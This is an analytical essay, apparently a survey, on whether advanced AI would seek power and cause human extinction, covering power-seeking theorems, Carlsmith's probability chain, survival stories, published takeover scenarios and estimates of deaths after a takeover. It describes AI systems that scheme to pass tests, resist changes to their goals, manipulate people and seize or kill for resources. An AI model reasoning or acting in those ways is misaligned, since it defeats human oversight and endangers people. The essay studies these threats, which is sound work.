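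Another reply is that overfitting supports the opposite conclusion. Overfitting used to be a serious problem, and networks do well today partly because researchers found ways to prevent it, so anyone who predicted it would have been right. We don't yet know what prevents scheming, and if Yudkowsky is right, developers may not get many attempts to find out.

Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. A developer can catch overfitting by testing the network on examples it hasn't seen, but a schemer would try to pass the developer's tests. The success of neural networks is good evidence that training tends to find general solutions among a huge number of bad ones, but much weaker evidence that those solutions include honest motives. I think Belrose and Pope's essay makes a strong case against counting alone, but it leaves open how likely scheming is for other reasons.

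### Two bullseyes

In the bullseye framework, a sceptic's way of combining the two counts, AI development is a race to hit one of two targets first, either an AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone or an AI that could. Each target can be hit or missed, which gives four combinations.

| | Unable to conquer the world | Able to conquer the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't want to** | Flawed tool: accidents and misuse, but humanity survives | Friendly superman: enormous benefits, some harm from misunderstandings |
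| **Wants to** | Warning shot: it attacks and loses, and people learn from this | Human extinction |

The last box also includes enslavement, so it would be more accurate to call it "AI takeover".

According to the framework, developers build AIs to hit the safe target rather than picking them at random from the space of possible minds. An AI that mainly valued screaming profanities at everyone, for example, wouldn't last long in development. People who expect doom reply that training pushes AIs only part of the way to the target, because a deceptive AI can look just like a safe one.

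If this objection works against counting goals, it works equally well against counting abilities. Developers don't pick an AI's abilities at random either. They spend enormous sums making AIs more capable, and can measure ability much more easily than motives. The fact that most possible minds couldn't conquer the world is therefore weak evidence about the minds companies are trying to build.

The framework's better argument about ability is that being brilliant at one thing doesn't make you good at everything. Bobby Fischer was a great chess player who believed absurd conspiracy theories. Similarly, an AI could be excellent at its job but very bad at taking over the world, which nobody trained it to do. One objection is that companies want AIs that can plan, persuade, write software, do research and run large organisations, which are most of the skills a takeover would need. Abilities in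 general-purpose systems also tend to improve together, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Sceptics answer that specialists would still beat generalists. The winner of an Olympic triathlon would lose a relay race against a team of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner. An AI that wanted to take over would have to defeat specialised AIs as well as people. This makes victory by a single system less likely, but it doesn't protect us from several hostile ones.

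The number of AIs also matters. In one of the framework's illustrative stories, each AI has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to conquer the world. Among a million such AIs, the expected number able to conquer the world is 0.001. Among a billion, it is one, and if the chances were independent, the probability of at least one would be about 63%. The story ends well because failed attacks lead governments to impose strict controls long before there are a billion AIs. That could happen, but it depends on hostile AIs attacking before they are able to win.

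### A theorem about most reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) put a version of the counting argument into mathematical form. Its agents act in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a fixed set of states. At each step, the agent takes an action that moves it to another state or keeps it where it is, and every state has a reward. An optimal policy is a plan that earns the most total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

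Take an agent with two possible actions. One shuts it down for good. The other keeps it on, after which it can settle permanently in any of three end states, A, B or C. The agent cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up, and each of the four rewards is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four states require the agent to stay on, so:

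P(staying on is optimal) = 3/4

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. With *k* end states instead of three, the probability is *k*/(*k* + 1), so an agent with 99 ways to stay on would choose one of them 99% of the time.

The theorem holds even if the rewards are not drawn independently. Suppose the rewards are known to be 4 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. An agent with these rewards will shut down. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four states, and only six give the 4 to being off. The other 18 make staying on optimal. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds in many larger worlds. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour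 keeping options open.

They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is its reward for being in *s*, which it can't affect. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two permanent states has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, and one that can choose among three has 3/4.

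The theorem covers only perfectly optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. It also requires that the agent can't reach the same states by some other action, which generally rules out choices the agent can undo. The step from the theorem to a threat to humanity is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents around them.

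### From staying on to killing everyone

The toy case shows why that step matters. Let A be a future in which the AI keeps working alongside people, B one in which it moves into space, and C one in which it kills everyone. Staying on is still optimal with probability 3/4, but killing everyone is optimal with probability 1/4, the same as shutting down. We could raise the probability that killing everyone is optimal by dividing C into many different futures without people, or lower it by dividing A into many futures with them, so the result again depends on the choice of measure.

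The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He hopes to get paid every month, but that is far from wanting to rule the world. An argument for AI takeover needs to show that AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity, while Turner and colleagues' theorem supports at most the claim that it would seek some power. Even showing that AI would seek to disempower humanity would not show that it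 would cause extinction.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AIs. They can show what might happen if designers used no judgment, so at most they show that designers should use some. Choosing good rewards may well be too hard for designers, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can never leave this network, where it does things like counting sheep. In the toy case, there would be 97 permanent dream states alongside A, B and C, and the agent would choose Dreamland 97% of the time. If that count is reliable, adding dream states is a remarkably easy way to make AI safe. But a clever agent would surely see that all those dreams are much the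 same as being off, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, and this undermines the original count as well.

His deeper objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he assigns to these four options, most of the results would favour a crime. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, nor does it mean he was lucky to turn out as he did.

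This works well for people, whose biology and upbringing make such values rare. For an AI, training would have to make them rare. Thorstad thinks it may do so fairly well, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. That is weak evidence, because a system can talk well about ethics without acting on it. His examples of training failures are more informative. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. Its goal was wrong, but much closer to the intended one than a randomly chosen goal would be. A goal close to the intended one can still be dangerous, as the cancer example shows.

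### If the goals really were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants an assumption that most critics reject, that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He calls this superintelligence Sia and asks what it would do if it were perfectly rational. No possible world is expected to satisfy Sia better than any other, and how much Sia likes one world cannot be inferred from how much it likes another.

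In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the acts are, even if one of them is killing everyone. Gallow also proves that in a realistic one-off choice among *n* acts, each act has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being Sia's choice. That minimum is 25% for three acts and about two in a million for 20. So a random superintelligence could be terrifying or nearly harmless depending on how many different acts we think it has, which is another reason to doubt that random draws are a good model.

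When there are more than two acts, or a series of choices, Gallow does find some biases. Under a slightly stronger assumption about the random draw, Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. It is also often more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose that if Sia keeps its desires, it can choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but if it changes them, it gets *a*. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible futures, so if each future is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps them two times out of three.

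In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even this. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about what counts as irrational, but an AI could still resist a change that it expects to make its current goal less likely to be achieved.

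Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices, which agrees with the toy case. Say Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and there are five prizes. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait on the first day with probability 4/5. But this bias isn't the same as wanting to survive, and it can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so a Sia that plans ahead and sticks to its plan would be much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

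A bias can make one outcome more likely than another while leaving both improbable. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

Gallow also differs from Turner and colleagues over what an agent might care about. In what Gallow calls a small-world decision, Sia has preferences only over results, such as which prize it gets. In a grand-world decision, it can also care about how the result came about. An AI that values calculating pi might prefer not to stop long enough to turn humanity into computers, even if it could calculate more digits afterwards. Gallow argues that real decisions are grand-world ones, which makes it harder to predict what a random agent would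 do.

Prediction is harder still because something useful may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because they have better uses for their time and would probably fail. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks a related question about what it means for an act to promote a goal. On one account, the act makes success more likely, but whether it does depends on what the act is compared with. Seizing a power station might give an AI a better chance of calculating pi than doing nothing, but a worse chance than continuing to use the computers it already has. Sharadin also considers accounts on which an act promotes a goal by fitting it, and concludes that neither approach supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

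### When the prize is absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the critics have gone slightly too far. He uses random goals to represent our ignorance about what an AI will want, without claiming that developers choose goals at random. If most goals would give an AI a reason to seek power, it is hard to be extremely confident that training has removed the tendency before the AI is released. Using counting this way is more modest than using it to predict doom, and easier to defend.

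Tarsney's model is more general than Turner and colleagues'. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. It maximises expected utility and can value the outcomes in any way. He finds that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but that this often doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. Suppose one option lets an agent reach outcome A or B, and another lets it reach C or D. We can't tell which option gives it more power without knowing which outcomes it wants, so if its goals are random, it is equally likely to choose either.

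The prediction becomes much stronger as an agent approaches absolute power. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and one option lets an agent choose freely among nine of them while the other leads to the tenth. Nine in ten agents with random goals will take the first option. If an option instead gives a free choice of all ten, no agent can do better by taking another option, whatever its goal, so the result no longer depends on a measure over goals. This is the best mathematical support for the worry about superintelligence, and it fits Bostrom's view that the danger depends on an AI's situation.

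But the listed outcomes must include everything the agent cares about. An AI that wants people to govern themselves can't get that by seizing control of them, however much power it has. The attempt might also fail or have drawbacks for the AI, so it may not let the AI choose freely among all the outcomes. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear whether training out undesirable tendencies will be difficult.

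The theorem also leaves open what the AI would do with absolute power. It shows only that the AI would want to be the one choosing the outcome, and some of the outcomes it could choose include people. To claim that it would probably choose a future without people, we would need to know something about its goals or go back to counting futures.

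## The steps between capability and extinction

Another way to examine the inference is to list every step that must happen between the arrival of capable AI and the death of the last human, and estimate how likely each one is. The two sceptics writing in Breakthrough Journal call for more of this analysis, with careful scrutiny of "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and of the mathematics behind the estimates. The best-known attempt is by Joe Carlsmith, who believes the danger is real.

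### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith considers AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research, but it need not be superintelligent. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly well what power over people would let it do.

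Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The deadline is 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
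| Some systems in use seek power in very damaging ways, costing perhaps a trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith reported this as about 5%, then revised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Raising the two 40% figures moderately, to 57%, would double the total.

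On Carlsmith's original numbers, the result would rise from 5.1% to 7.9% if it were certain that developers could build these systems by 2070, and to 9.9% if it were also certain that they would have strong incentives to do so. AI has improved so much since 2021 that his 65% estimate that they could build them by then now looks low, but raising it even to 100% would add less than three percentage points. Most of the remaining doubt is about what the systems would aim at and whether people could stop them.

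Carlsmith's 2021 estimates also imply an 8% chance that AIs do about a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power but never permanently disempower humanity. On these estimates, a failed or partial grab for power that damaging was more likely than a successful one.

People can survive an existential catastrophe, so the 95% in the last premise is not the probability that everyone dies. To estimate the risk of extinction, we would have to replace that premise with the probability that a disempowered humanity dies out. If that were 20%, the total would be about 1.1%, and if it were 90%, about 4.9%. The 20% and 90% are invented, and the six premises give no reason to prefer either.

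Other arguments of this kind also conclude with something short of extinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes one by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that AI capable of this is feasible, that competing groups will build it because none can hold back alone, and that some of it will be misaligned because alignment is hard.

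Carlsmith's argument also covers only one route. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, groups it with accounts in which flawed training produces AIs that seek power. The table does not cover a government using perfectly obedient AI to fight a war.

### Four ways to survive

A sceptic can attack any list like Carlsmith's by choosing its most speculative premise. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, try to shift the burden by asking sceptics to explain how humanity survives. Their argument for doom has only two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of them must be false, and the three philosophers discuss four main ways this could happen:

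- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne find a difficulty with each. A technical plateau would have to last despite large investments of money and talent, and despite AI systems that help to improve AI. It would also have to stop AI below the human level, because millions of human-level AIs could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. Some researchers think that making language models bigger will never teach them to plan, or that training data will run out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that these problems may matter for decades, but that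 their question is about the next few thousand years.

A ban would also have to last for millennia. Governments would need to agree that AI is an existential threat, give up its benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, but the larger accidents that would be more persuasive are also less likely. People would also have to blame the AI itself rather than an error its developers could fix. The reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard this is. According to Breakthrough Journal, people who play down such incidents usually blame poor programming or careless security. Even so, Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that several AI executives had endorsed slowing development for safety reasons by September 2026, although a slowdown is still far from a ban of that length.

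Alignment is difficult because AIs and people may compete for scarce resources, and because an AI may object to people's plans to control it. Oversight gets harder as AI improves, since a more powerful system needs a more reliable safeguard, and there are limits to how reliable a safeguard can be.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the probability of doom by assuming that the earlier layers of safety have failed and asking how likely the next one is to work. The probability that humanity is destroyed is then:

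P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(no alignment, given both) × P(no oversight, given all three)

Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed. The probability of doom is then 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is 66%. The philosophers conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. How much confidence that takes depends on what counts as significant. A 69% chance for each layer would bring the probability of doom below 1%. That figure doesn't sound unreasonable for one layer, but it is harder to defend for all four.

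These probabilities are also conditional. A world that fails to ban dangerous AI because hardly anyone is worried about it will probably spend little on alignment and oversight too. If, in that world, alignment and oversight each had a 20% chance of working and the other two stayed at 50%, the probability of doom would be 16%.

There may be more ways to survive than these four stories describe, and each would lower the total probability of doom. For example, several badly aligned AIs might keep each other in check without human oversight. Besides extinction, "doom" here includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can't make meaningful choices about their lives. Losing political control alone doesn't count. The philosophers invite readers to substitute a stricter definition and note that this would lower the probability.

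### The checkpoint argument

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, see many more obstacles. They accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths. They also accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause extinction, but think this is very unlikely. They say every path to extinction has "checkpoints" where people would notice the growing danger and could step in.

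One argument against extinction considers how one species wipes out another. It can outcompete the other for resources, hunt or consume it, or ruin its environment. On this argument, AI doesn't compete with us for resources, because we supply its electricity, chips and networks. It could do without us only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centre construction and everything that connects them. This would take great advances in robotics, which progresses more slowly than software. Until then, a superintelligence would have as much reason to preserve us as we have to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. AI also can't hunt us unless governments give it weapons of mass destruction, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build.

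In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, AI professor Toby Walsh makes the point in more practical terms. He says an AI trying to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission. Interest groups would take it to court and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers, as people already do with data centres.

These obstacles are real, but a chance to stop only helps if people want to take it. Companies want automated factories and more computing power, and may regard each step towards them as progress. Richards and colleagues' argument from dependence also holds only until the automation is finished, because an AI would then no longer have that reason to wait. Even before then, the AI would need only enough people to run its supply chain, which might be far fewer than eight billion.

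Richards and colleagues cite the plants of the Late Devonian to show that superior intelligence isn't what causes extinctions. The plants spread rapidly, changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, though they had no plan and weren't competing with most of the species that died out. The example also supports the other side, because MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill people in the same way, as a side effect of growth.

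Richards and colleagues' weakest answer is to the risk of manipulation. To counter a superintelligence that might talk people into building power stations or releasing weapons for it, they recommend the kind of training and software that protects people from phishing. These measures are sensible against today's scams but would probably not be enough against something more persuasive than the best human persuaders.

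### All of the steps, or any of them

According to the checkpoint argument, extinction happens only if every step in a series succeeds. The bullseye framework has a shorter version of this structure, in that an AI must be both willing and able to conquer the world. RAND researchers who studied extinction also list requirements, all of which an AI would have to meet.

Nate Soares argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that survival, rather than extinction, requires everything to go right, and that any one failure could lead to ruin. He thinks somebody must have a workable plan for using AI to make the world safe, a leading organisation must adopt it and have time to carry it out, and researchers must solve alignment well enough for the plan to succeed.

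The choice between these structures can matter more than the probabilities. Take ten events, each with a 50% chance of happening. If disaster requires all ten and they are independent, its probability is:

0.5^10 = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%

If any one of them is enough, the probability is:

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%

Two people could agree about every event and still disagree a thousandfold about the disaster.

But the events are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the world has a 50% chance of being careless about AI and a 50% chance of being careful. If it is careless, each event has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is careful, each has a 10% chance. Each event still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that they all happen is much higher than if they were independent.

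| How the ten events are related | All ten needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| More likely in a careless world | 17% | 83% |
| All happen or none do | 50% | 50% |

Positive correlation raises the probability that every step in a long chain happens, and lowers the probability that at least one of many separate threats does. Both sides therefore have a reason to be less confident than calculations that assume independence suggest.

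MIT FutureTech, a research group, reported a survey in which experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warned against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, that calculation would give an 85% probability of at least one catastrophe.

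Splitting a prediction into stages can also make the outcome look too unlikely. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Trump's win doesn't prove that the 2% was wrong, but the estimate for each stage should assume that the earlier ones have already happened. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, for example, has to assume that AIs have already seized enough power to do enormous damage. Those AIs would be formidable, but governments would also be alarmed, so it isn't obvious whether the estimate should be higher or lower.

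### Many routes with steps in common

A realistic model combines both structures. There may be many routes to extinction, any of which is enough, but each has several steps that must all succeed. If there are ten independent routes of five steps each, and every step has a 50% chance of succeeding, then each route has about a 3% chance overall. The chance that at least one route succeeds is about 27%.

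If all ten routes share two steps, such as somebody building a sufficiently capable AI and that AI wanting to take over, the total falls to 18%. Even with a million routes, it could never rise above 25%, because all of them fail if either shared step fails. This limits what anyone can conclude from a long list of scenarios. Every route to extinction also has to end with the death of the last survivors, and having many ways to start a catastrophe doesn't make that ending any easier.

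*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers some support for this. In the literature it reviewed, scenarios in which AI does irreversible harm on the scale of extinction were less common than scenarios of limited loss of control. It suggests two explanations. The extinction-level scenarios may involve too many unknowns to describe clearly, or there may not be many ways to reach such an outcome, which is the only one of the two explanations that would be reassuring.

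People who expect AI to cause human extinction often struggle to describe how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its handling of the risk, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", the Los Angeles Times reported. A common defence is that nobody needs to predict a chess program's moves to predict that it will beat them. That is true, but we can make that prediction because we know the program's goal is to win and what winning means. The comparison gives us a reason to expect a superintelligence to achieve its goals, but not to expect that those goals include a world without people or that it would produce one by accident.

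### What the published scenarios contain

A 2026 review called AIxrisks tried to collect every complete scenario that researchers have published. According to РБК-Украина's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report, the reviewers screened 3,184 documents and found 58 that described at least one full path to an existential outcome. These contained 95 scenarios, which the reviewers sorted into eight families under three headings:

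- **AI takes control of the future:** one uncontrolled system, several independent systems, a coordinated group of AIs, or a gradual handover of authority by people.
- **A few people hold the power:** an AI-backed totalitarian regime, or extreme inequality after AI pushes people out of work.
- **AI makes people more destructive:** inventions with fatal consequences, or automated war.

РБК-Украина gives 60, 1 and 3 scenarios for the three headings. These add up to 64 rather than the total of 95, so either 31 scenarios are missing or at least one of the figures is wrong. The total is more useful than the breakdown.

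Fewer than 2% of the documents contained a complete path, but this doesn't show that the worry is mostly hand-waving, because reviewers screen whatever their searches turn up, and much of that was never meant to describe a path. *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, describes what appears to be the same project. That project gathered its first documents from academic databases and from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and it excludes documents that only cite other people's scenarios. This is a good way to find out which routes researchers have already thought of, but they may have missed some and imagined others that couldn't happen. The AIxrisks reviewers warn that the probability of a family of scenarios can't be inferred from the number of scenarios in it.

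РБК-Украина doesn't report how many of the 95 scenarios leave nobody alive, which would be the most important number for the inference to extinction. The review counted extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent dystopia as existential outcomes, and most of the eight families could end in any of the three. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers events that kill "all or almost all" humans, which leaves some room for survivors, and presents these events as possibilities that people can work to prevent.

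### Sudden and gradual routes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions caused by AI reinforce one another and gradually weaken political and economic institutions, until society crosses a threshold and can't recover. No single AI needs to have this as a goal or be capable of causing it. For example, a country might lose trusted news, then stable jobs, then the ability to hold elections whose results people accept, and then suffer a cyberattack whose damage it could once have repaired.

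An accumulative risk differs from both the chain and the list of separate threats because it requires enough of the disruptions but no particular one. If society collapses when at least seven of the same ten events happen, the probability of collapse is 17% with independent 50% chances and 49% in the example with a careless and a careful world. Someone who studies each problem separately can therefore greatly underestimate an accumulative risk.

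*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and other gradual scenarios for gaps in their mechanisms, and concludes that their forecasts are "rather unlikely". Gradual scenarios, unlike sudden ones, do give people time to repair damage and change laws, so the hypothesis has to explain why the disruptions would outpace the repairs for years. Competition between firms or countries might be one reason, if whoever slowed down to make repairs would fall behind.

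An accumulative route also leads most naturally to collapse, which leaves survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore requires a separate explanation of why humanity's chances of "preservation or recovery" would fail, in addition to how AI could do the damage. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten events. If ten isolated groups survived a collapse and each independently had a 50% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all of them would be about 0.1%. If the same poisoned atmosphere or hunting machines threatened every group, that chance could be close to 50%.

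## Whether an AI in control would kill everyone

If AI systems took over while most of humanity was still alive, whether they then killed everyone would depend on what they stood to gain or lose by it. Some researchers doubt that a takeover would leave everyone dead, even though they take the risk of one very seriously.

### What an indifferent AI would gain

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that doesn't care about people. It could burn the biosphere for energy, as animals do when they eat. With the extra energy it could finish its projects a little sooner, and its space probes might reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range. Asteroids and the Sun offer far more energy, but the AI could use all of these sources, and it would harvest the biosphere as long as it got more energy out than it put in. It might also surround the Sun with solar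 collectors, which would make Earth freeze.

An AI that could do this would gain relatively little energy from burning the biosphere. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release roughly 2 × 10^22 joules. Earth absorbs that much energy from sunlight in about two days, and the Sun emits it in about 50 millionths of a second. An AI that cared only about energy would still take it, but almost any reason to leave the biosphere alone would outweigh so small a gain.

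Soares also thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill us than to watch everyone closely enough to stop us building a rival superintelligence. One commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

### The price of sparing people

Christiano replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from speed, because the AI would not have to slow industrial growth to avoid wrecking the climate. He thought keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

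We can check this guess with some cosmology. Because the universe is expanding, a probe leaving Earth today at nearly the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of reachable galaxies lost is about three times the share of distance lost:

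share lost per year of delay ≈ 3 × 1/16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

That is about one part in 5.5 billion for a year's delay and one part in 66 billion for a month's, which is within Christiano's range. An AI would also give up little energy by leaving Earth its sunlight, since the planet absorbs only about one three-billionth of the Sun's output.

A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people happily spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI had even a faint preference for keeping us alive, that preference could outweigh what it would gain by killing us, because the gain would be so small. But a faint preference for getting rid of us would matter just as much. The outcome would therefore depend on the AI's attitude to people, and the small gain from killing us is no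 reason to expect that attitude to be kind.

An AI might also spare people without caring about them. It might suspect that it is in a simulation run by people who kept control of their own AIs and who reward AIs for behaving kindly after a victory. Sparing humanity would then be a sensible precaution that would take few resources. It might also expect to meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for our survival. Christiano thinks such reasons are quite strong when so little is at stake. Soares agrees that an AI might save recordings of our brains and sell them to aliens. But he says that a related argument, that an AI should cooperate with distant minds even if they can never communicate, has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. Nobody knows whether a real AI would take any of these reasons seriously.

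### What slight concern might preserve

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He doubts this would save us, because the AI might remake us to suit its other preferences, much as people trying to preserve a wilderness might redesign it to stop wild animals from suffering. He counts replacing us with an improved copy as killing us. He thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about people as they are is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

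Another commenter thought this made Soares's public warnings misleading, because most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who gets the distant galaxies. If many people would probably survive, the commenter argued, telling them that everyone will die is like a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will kill 100% of humanity. Soares replied that all the plausible futures he can see for humanity include something he would call death, even if a copy of us later wakes up in an alien zoo. He also said that his essay was only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do.

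In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024), one participant objects that inheriting "a sliver of kindness" from humans tells us very little, because both the Buddha and Stalin had at least that much, and asks how many of your children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for its meat. The dog example is a good reason to worry about an AI that is fighting for its survival, but a weaker reason to worry about one that has already won, because sparing us would take so few of its resources.

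### Deaths in the struggle, from industry and on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) how many people now living would die if misaligned AIs had seized effectively all power. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort", but they separate the causes of death more clearly than most writing on the subject.

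| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Lesser death tolls |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases where everyone does |
| Deliberate killing | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industry doesn't kill everyone. If we treat the three chances of extinction as independent, the total is:

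1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 0.22

Greenblatt rounds his total to 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, so the average death toll is about half of humanity (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

How many people died in the struggle would depend on how strong the AI was. A weak AI might have to carry out threats, release a pandemic or kill most people to be sure of keeping power, while a strong one could win without doing so. An AI might even need human allies for a while. Failed attempts by other AIs to take control could also kill many people.

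In his reply to Soares, Christiano considered war between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days later hardly matters if AIs act together, but in a war it could decide who wins, so neither side could easily spare the time to protect people. Soares doesn't expect long fights of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

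Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion begins with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, whether it cares about them or expects a reward. He gives a 20% chance that such a small reason would not be enough, so the chance that it exists and is enough is:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AI gives people's survival more than a thousandth of its concern, which makes the outlook slightly better. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

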